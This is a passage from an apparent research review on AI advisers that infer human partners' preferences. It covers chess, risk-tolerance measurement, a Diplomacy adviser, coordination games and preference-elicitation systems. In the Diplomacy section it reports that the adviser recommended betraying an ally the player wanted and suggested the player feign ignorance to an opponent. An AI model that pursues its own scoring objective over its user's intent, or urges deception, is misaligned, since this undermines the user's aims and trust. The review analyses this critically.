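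Badanin had language models describe how one side played in a single game, to provide training data for a chess program that follows instructions about style. Another language model tried to pick the described game out of four. With descriptions based only on the list of moves, it was right 29 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This rose to 74 per cent when the describing model also received measurements from ordinary software, such as when the player castled and how many pieces they sacrificed. Even then, about 4.6 per cent of the descriptions from the main model, Gemma 4 31B, contradicted the measurements. A second model often described sacrifices that never happened. An adviser that uses a language model to describe a partner's play should therefore calculate such facts separately. A description of one game also can't show which habits the player repeats.

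Language models can write useful explanations of chess. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), participants solved puzzles from a chess manual with no explanation, a human-written one, or one by OpenAI's o3. Both kinds of explanation helped, but the human-written ones helped more overall. The explanations described how to solve a puzzle and did not draw on the reader's past games.

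*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to coaching from a play history. The researchers trained a language model on records from many Lichess players, then tuned a separate copy to each of 30 players using 1,000 records per person. The tuned copies predicted 51 per cent of their players' moves, compared with 45 per cent for Maia-2 and 23 per cent for GPT-5.4 prompted to imitate each player. A capable general model may therefore need special training before it can imitate an individual's play.

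The researchers then had a chess tutor practise on one of these simulated students. Human experts rated its advice as more accurate and more personalised than advice from a tutor that had practised on GPT-5.4's imitation. The ratings don't show whether the players would improve. A language model had written the guidance in the chess training records, so the simulated students had not learned how the real players respond to a coach. The guidance always steered the student towards the engine's preferred move, so a tutor trained this way would try to talk Nina out of her gambit, whatever her reason for playing it.

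## Whether risk tolerance can be read from human choices

Nina's gambit gives up a knight for an attack that may fail, so an adviser might take it as a sign that she enjoys risk. This inference would help with her other decisions only if people have the same risk tolerance across different kinds of decisions. The adviser in the 40-point example made a similar assumption when it predicted that a partner who had been cautious for three rounds would be cautious in the next.

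### Gambles and questionnaires

Researchers measure risk tolerance in three main ways. In behavioural tasks, people choose among gambles or play simple games of chance, often for real money. In propensity questions, people say how willing they are to take risks, and in frequency questions, they say how often they do risky things, such as smoking or speeding.

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* combined data on 358 measures of risk tolerance from people who had taken them more than once. Answers to questions about how willing people are to take risks, or how often they take them, were almost as stable over time as scores for the major personality traits. Results from behavioural tasks were much less stable, and varied more than even people's reports of their moods and emotions. This is a problem for an adviser that learns from choices,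 because behavioural tasks are the measures that most resemble a play history.

Behavioural tasks also give inconsistent measures of risk tolerance. In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) gave the same people several tasks. Each person's measured caution varied across tasks, and so did the ranking of people by caution. The inconsistency remained under a more flexible model of choice, in which people can misjudge probabilities and mind losses more than they enjoy gains. It arose partly because people changed their decision strategy from task to task. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct a preference when a task calls for one. If so, a person has no risk tolerance for the adviser to infer until a question prompts one. A less radical possibility is that people misunderstand some of the tasks, which would produce similar inconsistency even if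 everyone had a stable risk tolerance.

The evidence for a general trait is better when researchers combine many measures. In 2017, Frey and colleagues analysed 39 measures of all three kinds, looking for factors that could explain why people who score high on one also score high on others. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, which reuses their results, reports that a single general factor captured 61 per cent of the variation their model could explain. Seven narrower factors covered health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work, and choices among lotteries. When just over 100 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones (1 would be perfect agreement). According to *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, no behavioural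 task was that stable.

People seem to have something like a general risk tolerance, but a single task gives only a rough indication of it. Choices among lotteries needed a separate factor, which suggests that a record of someone's gambles partly reflects how they handle gambles in particular.

Even stable questionnaire answers can be a poor guide to behaviour. A person might describe themselves as adventurous every year and never do anything adventurous. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* gives the result of one recent test in its title. An adviser would probably do better to ask about the kind of decision it is helping with than about risk in general.

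### A gamble before a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people's choice of gamble predicts how they play a game. Each participant first picked one of six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest paid 28 points either way, and the riskiest paid 2 or 70. The points were worth real money.

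The participants then played in pairs, as two companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each got 50 if they tied. But winners and players who tied could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

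Fernández Domingos and Han announced in advance that they would test whether people's choice of gamble predicted their Unsafe moves, and found that it did not. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalysed the same data. Each step towards a riskier gamble went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in Unsafe moves, and the correlation was −0.015 across 341 people. Whichever gamble people had picked, they played Unsafe between 49 and 62 per cent of the time on average. The second study describes its result as an independent reproduction, but it used the same participants, and both original researchers were among its authors. It therefore confirms the calculation, but a new group of players could still behave differently.

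Unreliable measurement can hide a real relationship. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If the choice of gamble and the share of Unsafe moves each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 341 people, chance could shift the observed correlation by about 0.1 in either direction. A weak positive relationship is therefore still possible, but it would be of little use to an adviser.

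The rules of the race also give cautious and bold players little reason to behave differently. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 60 per cent. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move is enough to win and carries a setback risk of about 7 per cent. Playing Unsafe exactly once is the best strategy for both a risk-neutral player and a cautious player whose utility is the square root of points.

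Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, the risk-neutral player should also play Unsafe in all nine rounds. The race then ends in a tie, with a 40 per cent chance of keeping 68 points, or 27 on average. The cautious player values that chance at only 11 points, and does better to play Safe once and lose the race, which guarantees 16.6 points because losers face no setback. The other eight moves should still be Unsafe because they earn more points. The opponent's behaviour therefore changes the best number of Unsafe moves from one to eight or nine, while caution changes it by at most one.

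The example shows why an Unsafe move is weak evidence of a taste for risk, even though real players don't do these sums and can't know how long the race will last. For the same reason, the experiment can't rule out a stable risk tolerance that would matter more in a game with different payoffs.

The course of the race predicted people's choices better than their gambles did. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just played it. *Humans Are More Diverse* fitted a separate prediction model with five pieces of information about the race. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the five's combined influence on the model's predictions.

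These findings are less solid than the result about gambles, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them only after their planned tests had failed. The effect of falling behind, which gives their paper its title, depended on what both players had just done and on which other variables the analysis included. In an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the effect of the opponent's last move was less than half as large and fell just short of statistical significance. The fullest version of the main analysis explained little of the variation in people's moves, with a fit of 0.04 on a scale where 0.2 counts as excellent, so an adviser given all this information about its partner's race would still often be wrong about the next move.

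*Humans Are More Diverse* did find one link between the original gamble and how people played. When the researchers grouped players by their sequence of moves, the groups differed in which gambles their members had picked. Risk tolerance may therefore affect how someone plays without changing how often they play Unsafe. The researchers made this comparison without predicting its result, so it needs a test on new players.

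### What language models assume about people

A language model's expectations about how people handle risk affect what it infers from a partner's choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied these expectations by asking models from 2024 which of two gambles a person would choose. They used 9,831 pairs of gambles, each with choices from at least 15 people.

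When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payoff. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with that rule at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions correlated with those choices at 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions fitted a mixture of two patterns, one of which ignored the probabilities. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, which were closer to those the human participants had made.

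"Rational" here means choosing the option with the higher average payoff, so someone who understands the odds and still prefers a sure 40 points to a gamble worth 50 on average counts as irrational, although they may simply dislike risk. The test therefore can't show whether the models underestimate how often people make mistakes or how cautious they are. Either error could lead an adviser to mistake a cautious partner for a misinformed one, or the reverse.

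Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They gave the models 47 choices among groups of sweets and had them rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For instance, picking one sweet over two others suggests a stronger liking than picking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, so that people were choosing the least bad option, the correlation was 0.87.

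People's rankings in this task also closely follow the assumption that others choose rationally. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on gambles in which people expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than those others actually were. A person checking an adviser's reading of someone else's choices may therefore find it convincing because they make the same mistake. Even when human judges agree with the reading, it still has to be compared with the partner's later choices.

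In these tests, the models predicted the choices of people in general and had no play history to learn from. An adviser that has seen several of its partner's choices could correct a bad starting assumption, and models released since 2024 may start with better assumptions.

*Humans Are More Diverse* gives some evidence about newer models, though the models played the race themselves rather than predicting what people would do. The researchers gave models one of six descriptions of their risk tolerance, adapted from the scale of gambles that the human participants had used. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 percentage points for GPT-5-nano, 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 98 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Among the human participants, that share barely differed across the scale.

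The models were following an instruction, so their behaviour isn't evidence of any risk tolerance of their own. But a developer might well simulate a partner by giving a language model the partner's score from a risk questionnaire and asking it to act accordingly. These results suggest that the simulation would greatly exaggerate how much the score matters to the partner's choices.

### Knowledge of the task and of the person

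Before an adviser has seen a partner make any choices, it could base its expectations on what people generally want from this kind of decision or on facts about that partner. Arcanjo and colleagues compared these two kinds of prior using the language model Qwen3-32B.

The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it was given any of the user's choices. Personal facts include age, income and, in some data sets, habits or access to a car. The last two columns are for a statistical model trained on hundreds of other people's choices in the same task.

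| Choices | No information | Language model, task only | Language model, task and personal facts | Other people's choices | Other people's choices and personal facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| New cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
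| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

The language model's two largest gains over having no information, for travel in Switzerland and London, somewhat overstate how well it did, because the prior with no information did worse there than random guessing. Random guessing would have been right about 35 per cent of the time for Switzerland and 25 per cent for London.

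Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a developer would have to survey to get an equally good prior. On a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the number was between about 6 and 40, depending on the data set. On accuracy alone, it was at most about 6, except on the beer data set, where it was about 65. So a developer who can run even a small survey should usually do so.

Adding personal facts improved the language model's predictions in three data sets and made them worse in four. In those four, the same facts barely changed the accuracy of the statistical model (last two columns), which could learn from real choices how much they mattered. The language model seems to have adjusted its estimates for differences between groups that were small or absent in the data. Stereotypes can do harm in this way, by making an adviser's guess about a person worse than if it had treated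 them like anyone else. The drops were only 1 to 4 percentage points, with 100 test users in each data set, so some of them may be due to chance.

Facts about people's circumstances and habits seem to help the language model more than demographic facts do, but not always. The Londoners' facts included whether they had a driving licence and whether their household had a car, which limit how someone can travel. The beer drinkers had stated what they usually drank and how much they usually paid. For the credit cards, the language model had only age, gender and income, and its accuracy fell. However, the car buyers' facts also included practical ones, such as whether they could charge a car at home, and the language model gained nothing from them.

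A user's choices can quickly correct a poor first guess. In three of the data sets, the method that began with no information caught up in accuracy after one choice from the user. Giving the language model the user's past choices and asking for a prediction was never significantly better than updating a prior, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

None of the seven data sets measures risk tolerance, so they can't show how well a language model would guess it from someone's age or gender. An adviser has less reason to trust such a guess about risk tolerance than one about beer, because even careful measurements of risk tolerance give conflicting results.

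### Chatbots and bankers

Banks have to estimate their clients' risk tolerance before they recommend investments. The University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025) summarises a study in which Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie compared chatbots with bankers at this task. Bankers from one Swiss bank read ten client descriptions, which covered finances, aims, experience and attitude to risk, and rated each client from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, rated every client 16 times.

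Hens and Nordlie found that the chatbots' scores did not differ significantly from the bankers' for about half of the clients, and that the remaining differences would have had little economic effect. But the chatbots tended to apply general rules and miss details particular to a client. Hens and Nordlie conclude that chatbots could offer a second opinion but could not replace an adviser.

The bankers' average score is a weak standard of accuracy, since their ratings varied more than the chatbots' did. The clients were fictional, and nobody knew their correct scores. The chatbots' greater consistency doesn't make them more accurate either, because a program can repeat the same mistake every time. The descriptions also included each client's attitude to risk, so the chatbots had to weigh a stated preference against the client's circumstances, which is much easier than inferring that preference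 from a history of trades. A later study of financial advice had language models ask people about their preferences directly.

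## Studies of advice and cooperation with live partners

The bankers and chatbots rated fictional clients, so nobody could act on the ratings and find out whether they helped. Prediction scores don't measure whether a model helps anyone either. The chess models of individual players, for example, predicted the players' moves but gave them no advice. When live people receive the advice or take part in the task, researchers can measure how well they do.

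### Advice during a game of *Diplomacy*

Gu and colleagues tested PHOLUS, the *Diplomacy* adviser, in twelve games with 41 human players. Some were veterans from online *Diplomacy* sites and tournaments, and others were novices who had never played the game and came mainly from university board-game clubs. In each game, two to five people played against each other and Cicero, the program that generates PHOLUS's advice. A player wins by holding more than half of the board's supply centres, the spaces that count as points.

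At the start of each ten-minute turn, players entered the moves they had in mind, then negotiated. PHOLUS used those moves, the player's messages and the state of the board to work out what Cicero would do in the player's place, and showed the result as advice. It recalculated the advice whenever the player sent a message. Each turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to see suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

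| Players | Suggested moves | Accepted | Suggested messages | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 872 | 32.6% | 1,413 | 6.3% |
| Veterans | 2,807 | 6.4% | 2,912 | 3.4% |

Acceptance is a poor measure of influence, though, because many players reworded a suggested message instead of accepting it. When PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?", one player wrote "Do you want to bounce in Galicia again?", which counts as a rejection.

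At the start of a turn, an average of 80 per cent of the novices' moves already matched PHOLUS's advice, and this agreement fell by 10 per cent by the end of the turn. Gu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that novices did not follow the advice blindly. But PHOLUS had access to the players' own moves and messages, so a match could mean either that the player followed the advice or that PHOLUS based its advice on what the player was already doing.

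The researchers measured whether advice helped by counting the supply centres each player gained or lost per turn. They fitted a regression that controlled for the player's country, experience and the number of turns played. Having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 centres per turn, or one centre every 20 turns. Message advice alone was also associated with a loss. Move advice was associated with a slight gain, and combining move and message advice was associated with a larger gain.

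The loss may be partly due to timing. A good message can win an ally whose help arrives several turns later, when the player may be seeing a different kind of advice. Scoring each turn separately would then credit the wrong kind of advice. Changing the advice every turn gave the researchers 1,070 turns to compare, but turns from the same game affect one another, so they provide much less evidence than 1,070 independent trials would.

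The results for novices are encouraging. In five games where novices received both kinds of advice, only one player dropped out, compared with three or four in a typical game. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. But no group of novices played whole games without advice, so nobody knows how these players would have done alone.

Gu and colleagues also conclude that advice can help people who don't follow it. This is plausible, since a suggested move may alert a player to a threat even if the player rejects it. However, some of the players counted as rejecting messages had in fact used them.

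### Why PHOLUS recommended attacks on a wanted ally

The recommendations to attack a prospective ally, described earlier, probably arose because the player's messages and moves could change Cicero's assessment of the game but not its objective. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that PHOLUS chose moves for their "optimal utility" and could not base them on a broader intention, such as allying with Germany to defeat Austria.

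Information about the player could make this problem worse. Suppose a player sincerely offers England an alliance, and England responds by leaving its coast undefended. If the adviser's goal is to gain as many centres as possible, taking the player's message into account gives it more reason to recommend attacking England, which is the opposite of what the player would want.

One player avoided a similar mismatch by ignoring the advice. Playing as Italy, they had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, PHOLUS suggested that the player feign ignorance. The player instead asked Turkey to support the unit in Warsaw, and held the city. In a survey after the games, players said the suggested messages were useful for quick, simple communication but often conflicted with their alliances. Veterans said the suggested moves often matched their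 own but could be short-sighted in complex positions.

The regression counted a turn as a success if the player gained a centre, even if they did so by following PHOLUS's advice to betray an ally they wanted to keep. To count this as bad advice, the researchers would have needed to know that the player cared more about the alliance than the centre.

The experiment also doesn't show that modelling the player helped. Whenever PHOLUS gave advice, it had access to the player's messages and moves, so the researchers could only compare this advice with no advice. Cicero won eight of the twelve games, and a strong program's advice might help a novice just as much if it took no account of the individual player. A version of PHOLUS with access only to the board would have tested this.

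### Agreeing on names for ambiguous shapes

An adviser also has to learn how its partner sees and describes a situation. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, using tangrams, which are figures made of geometric shapes. One player describes a figure, and the other has to pick it out of a grid of ten. After each round, the players learn whether the choice was right and swap roles. Each figure comes up five times over 50 rounds, so a pair can settle on a name such as "the ice skater" and reuse it.

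The researchers kept data from 109 people, who played with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-5 without knowing which. GPT-5 also played with a copy of itself. In the table, word overlap is the share of words shared by two successive descriptions of the same figure.

| Pair | Correct in first ten rounds | Correct in last ten rounds | Words per description at the end | Word overlap at the end |
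|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% | About 30 | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | About 99% | 56 | About twice that of two people |

GPT-5 could agree on names with a partner, since two copies of it improved from 56 per cent to near-perfect accuracy, but it did much worse with people. Part of the difference was style. Pairs of people used analogies in 68 per cent of their descriptions, while pairs of GPT-5 copies used them in 5 per cent and tended to describe shapes and angles instead.

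Players generally reused more of a description's words if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 did this when playing with its copy, but showed no significant tendency to do it when describing figures to a person. It made little use of the game's feedback about which descriptions that person had understood.

In a second experiment, with 142 people, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Pairs of a person and GPT-5 then used messages as short as those of human pairs, and chose correctly more often than pairs given the original instructions. They were still less accurate than human pairs and had less word overlap. GPT-5 reused successful wording more under the new instructions, so a failure to learn from feedback can't fully explain the gap.

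Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions, as two copies of GPT-5 have from the start. A simpler explanation also fits the results: GPT-5 misreads some of the figures, and its copy misreads them in the same way, so the two could still agree on a name. The researchers also refined the new instructions in games between copies of GPT-5, so instructions developed with human partners might have worked better. An adviser that explains a decision in terms its partner doesn't share could have the same difficulty, however well it has inferred what the partner wants.

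### Learning a partner's timing

Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026), in *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, studied coordination without language, using a two-player version of the card game *The Mind*. Both players try to play their cards, numbered from 1 to 100, in ascending order without communicating. Each player has one card in the first level, two in the second, and so on up to ten. There are no turns, so the only clue to a partner's cards is how long the partner waits. Playing a card while the partner still holds a lower one is an error.

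The 150 people in the study and the AI models never played together. Each played with programs whose strategies the researchers had written, because it is hard to tell who is adapting to whom when both strategies are unknown. A "linear" program waited half a second for every number between the last card played and its own lowest card. If the last card was 30 and it held 40, it waited five seconds. A "Bayesian" program treated the partner's silence as evidence, using this formula:

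P(silence for t seconds | partner's lowest card) = exp(−(t / (tempo × gap))²)

The gap is the difference between the partner's card and the last one played, and the tempo is half a second. After a 30 is played, the formula gives five seconds of silence a probability of 2 per cent if the partner's lowest card is 35 and 78 per cent if it is 50, so the silence makes the higher card much more likely. The program played once it was 85 per cent confident that its own card was the lowest. Some versions of both programs also adjusted their tempo to the partner's, and a fifth program played at random.

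When their partner was one of the more sophisticated programs, people and the larger AI models mostly timed their actions as the Bayesian strategy predicted. Some models that received the game as text matched or beat people on speed and success, although their time was simulated. Models that used the same screen as the participants could match people's success rate but took much longer.

The researchers also tested whether players got better with a particular partner. This table shows the percentage of their own cards that players played too early, with partners that adjusted their tempo. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's leading model from September 2026.

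| Player | Partner | First third of the game | Last third of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Linear | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Bayesian | 10.0 | 7.2 |

The programs' error rates barely changed, so the improvement came mainly from the people. Yang and colleagues suggest that leading models may have learned a rational strategy but not how to adapt it to a partner through experience. The text-based models also seemed to respond to how many times the researchers had asked them whether to wait, rather than to how much time had passed.

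There is good evidence that people adapt, but weaker evidence that GPT-6 Astra doesn't. It played only ten games with each kind of partner, compared with 30 for people, and made fewer errors at the start, so it had less room to improve. With the Bayesian partner, its error rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, close to the 3.9-point drop for people. The last third of the game is also played almost entirely with the two largest hands, where the cards are closer together and probably harder to order, so a player could be learning somewhat even if its error rate stayed steady. The text-based models saw only the five most recent plays, which may be enough to estimate a partner's current tempo but not to learn from the whole game.

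GPT-6 Astra still finished with fewer errors than people did. Good default expectations can help a typical partner more than adaptation does, as with the flight advisers that assumed everyone likes cheap tickets.

People also tried to influence their partners. One participant reported pausing between cards to slow the other player down. This is a form of teaching and, as with the staples and paperclips, is easy to misread. Most participants described their strategy vaguely or not at all, and only 10 of the 150 mentioned counting or explicit timing. People may therefore describe their reasoning style poorly even when asked just after a decision.

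### Theory-of-mind scores and conversations with people

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Researchers usually test it in language models with stories, for example by asking where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether methods that raise scores on these tests also make models better at helping people.

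They applied four methods to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Two were prompts, one telling the model to anticipate the user's needs and the other telling it to take the user's perspective. The other two trained the model on theory-of-mind stories, one by having it imitate correct answers and the other by rewarding it for them. They used the reward method only on Llama.

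In simulated conversations about mathematics, physics, moral questions, editing and programming, none of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. GPT-4o's best overall score on one set of questions was 83.4 per cent, up from 83.2. In simulated conversations about emotional problems, the prompts generally raised scores for qualities such as listening and empathy, though GPT-4o's best overall score rose only from 7.37 to 7.58. Both kinds of training lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct.

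The researchers then recruited 100 people. Each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and discussed it over three rounds. In every round, they ranked replies from the original model and its modified versions without knowing which was which. Among those who used GPT-4o, the original's average rank was 2.53, and the modified versions averaged between 2.43 and 2.56. Agreement between people's rankings was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama, on a scale where 1 means everyone gave the same ranking. Neither result differed significantly from chance.

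Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were too small for people to notice, and that methods designed for stories don't prepare a model for a changing conversation. The first explanation is convincing for most versions, because even their gains on stories were modest. GPT-4o, for example, went from 49 per cent to between 51 and 52 on one story test. The explanation is less convincing for the Llama trained with rewards, which rose from 61 to 81 per cent on another story test. People ranked that version first only 11 per cent of the time, less often than any other.

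Despite the lack of agreement, participants may have had strong preferences that cancelled each other out. Some wanted empathy before advice, while others found it long-winded and wanted a list of things to do. Several disliked advice they had already tried, or said the model should have asked questions before offering solutions. A model that had learned one person's tastes might have satisfied that person consistently, but this study could not show it. Each conversation lasted only three rounds and continued from whichever reply the participant had ranked first, so a version often had to follow up on a reply another version had written.

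### Separating the partner model from the advice

None of these four studies compared the same adviser with and without information about a particular partner. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) made this comparison for a writing assistant, which based its suggestions on the sentences each participant had highlighted while reading for one group and on the full source texts for another. Personalisation increased superficial engagement with the reading and reduced people's sense of autonomy and ownership in their writing. However, participants knew which version they had, and the two versions used different amounts of text, so either could have contributed to the difference.

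A stricter test would give an adviser the partner's own history for some decisions and a stranger's for others, without telling the partner which. The adviser would have the same skill and a similar amount of information in both cases. If its advice worked better with the partner's own history, the improvement would be due to its model of the partner.

Tests with live partners should measure more than how much people like the advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study by Ruijten in which matching an AI system's communication style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system but did not make it more persuasive. An adviser could similarly earn high ratings by matching its partner's style without understanding what the partner wants.

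Even this test would not show whether the adviser had inferred the partner's goal correctly. The researchers set the goal in the tangram and card games, so success was easy to define but the players had no preferences of their own to infer. People had their own aims in *Diplomacy* and the conversations about personal problems, so the researchers had to use supply centres or rankings to measure success.

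As a modest improvement, researchers could ask each *Diplomacy* player before every turn which countries they want as allies, and hide the answers from PHOLUS. They could then count how often PHOLUS recommends attacking a country the player named. The answers would still be stated preferences, and they could change as players negotiate or read the advice.

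## Asking the partner compared with watching them

Asking a *Diplomacy* player which allies they want takes only a few seconds, but it interrupts someone who has ten minutes to negotiate. An adviser that can ask or wait needs a way to compare what it would learn from an answer with what it would learn from the partner's next choice.

Take again the partner who has chosen the sure 40 points three times. The adviser puts 57 per cent on caution, 41 per cent on a mistake about the odds and 2 per cent on risk-neutrality. Entropy expresses this uncertainty as a single number, in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. For this adviser, the entropy is:

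0.57 × log₂(1/0.57) + 0.41 × log₂(1/0.41) + 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02) = 1.10 bits

The adviser could ask what chance of winning the partner gives the gamble. If the partner truthfully says 30 per cent, they are misinformed and no uncertainty remains. If they say 50 per cent, they are cautious or risk-neutral. Caution then rises to 97 per cent, which leaves 0.22 bits. The adviser expects to hear "50 per cent" 59 per cent of the time, so on average 0.13 bits would remain. The expected information gain of a question is the difference between the entropy now and this average:

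expected information gain = entropy now − sum over answers of (probability of the answer × entropy after it)

For this question, the gain is about 0.98 bits before rounding.

Watching the partner face the same choice once more would give the adviser only about 0.02 bits of information on average. The entropy would fall to 1.02 bits if the partner took the sure 40 again, but rise to 1.28 bits if they gambled, because the adviser would have to give more weight to risk-neutrality. The next choice is fairly hard to predict, but mainly because all three kinds of partner are inconsistent. An unpredictable choice reveals little unless the hypotheses give it different probabilities.

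### When a question is worth asking

To judge whether asking would improve its advice, the adviser has to work out what it would recommend after each answer, because information gain doesn't measure this. Averaged over the three hypotheses, the gamble is worth about 36 points to the partner, so without asking, the adviser should recommend the sure 40. (The average uses 50 for the misinformed partner, which is how they would value the gamble if they knew the odds.) If the partner says 30 per cent, the adviser can correct them and recommend the gamble, which gains 10 points. The chance of that answer is 41 per cent, so asking is worth about 4 points in each remaining round.

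Watching one more choice is worth nothing by this measure, because the adviser would still recommend the sure 40 whichever option the partner took. Asking about the odds would also be worth nothing if winning the gamble gave 60 points instead of 100, because the sure 40 would then suit all three kinds of partner.

These figures assume a truthful answer. If the partner gave the wrong answer one time in five, the question would remove 0.27 bits of uncertainty and be worth about 1.6 points a round. Asking would remove as little uncertainty as watching if the partner answered wrongly about 40 per cent of the time.

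Asking can still be the worse option. A gain of 4 points may not justify interrupting a partner who has one round left. Some partners can't answer, and one who has never thought about the odds may make up a number. Even a sincere answer can fail to predict choices, as people's stated preferences often did in the flight study.

Language models can also ask badly. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 29 per cent of models' attempts to ask about preferences led to a response that suited the user less well than a generic response would have.

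### How elicitation systems choose questions

The simplest approach is to tell a language model to ask informative questions and then use the conversation to predict what the person wants. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* introduced this in 2023 as generative active task elicitation. The model can ask about anything, but the method doesn't calculate how much an answer would reveal.

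*Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis, 2023) added that calculation to a shopping task in which a customer wants one of ten products. GPT-4 proposes eight yes-or-no questions and judges which products fit each answer. The program then asks the question that should leave the least entropy. With ten equally likely products, a question that splits them evenly removes 1 bit, while one that singles out a single product removes 0.47 bits on average.

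In 150 such tasks, this method did better after three questions than two ways of prompting GPT-4 did after four. But GPT-4 also played the customers, so the same model wrote the questions, answered them and interpreted the answers. Real customers might understand a question differently from the model that wrote it.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, tested a more general system, OPEN, with real people. GPT-4 handles the language, and a Bayesian program keeps track of what the answers imply. To learn which news articles a person wants to read, OPEN works as follows:

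1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. GPT-4 ranks the features by importance. The program then draws many possible users at random, each with a positive or negative weight for every feature. The weights vary more for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The program considers questions that offer two imaginary articles with two features each, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain.
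4. GPT-4 puts the question into ordinary language and writes an example article for each option.
5. The person picks an option. The program gives more weight to the possible users who were likely to make the same choice, and draws a new set of users who resemble them. It then returns to step 3.
6. To predict which of two real articles the person will prefer, a language model identifies the features of each article, and the program averages the predictions for all the possible users.

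Suppose only two possible users remain, one who cares only about science and one who cares only about politics, each with a weight of 1. The adviser asks the user to choose between an article on science and cookery and another on politics and travel. Under OPEN's softmax choice model, the science lover picks the first article 73 per cent of the time and the politics lover picks it 27 per cent of the time. The answer would remove 0.16 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which user it is. If neither article mentioned science or politics, both users would choose at random and the answer would remove no uncertainty.

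Handa and colleagues assigned about 40 people to each of six combinations of methods for choosing questions and predicting preferences. Each person answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved most when OPEN also chose the questions. GPT-4 made worse predictions from people's answers to the same questions, so part of OPEN's advantage came from how it used the answers. The score measured improvement over a system's accuracy before the first answer, so systems got credit for learning quickly but not for a good initial guess.

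When GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions worked far better than asking people to choose between two options. People can convey much more in a sentence than in a single choice, but OPEN's program could only process choices. With open-ended questions, though, some participants complained that GPT-4 repeated questions or ignored parts of their answers.

The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but weights based on these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Handa and colleagues conclude that people's rankings are a poor guide to their preferences and that an adviser needs to know how much each feature matters. But the test is a little unfair to the participants, because someone who always avoids celebrity news could reasonably rank it as important, and the ranking wouldn't show that they dislike it.

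Later systems accept more kinds of answers or make better use of information about other people. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes each user's taste in films in a paragraph instead of a list of weights. In a test with 200 simulated users, its questions led to higher-rated recommendations than prompting alone did.

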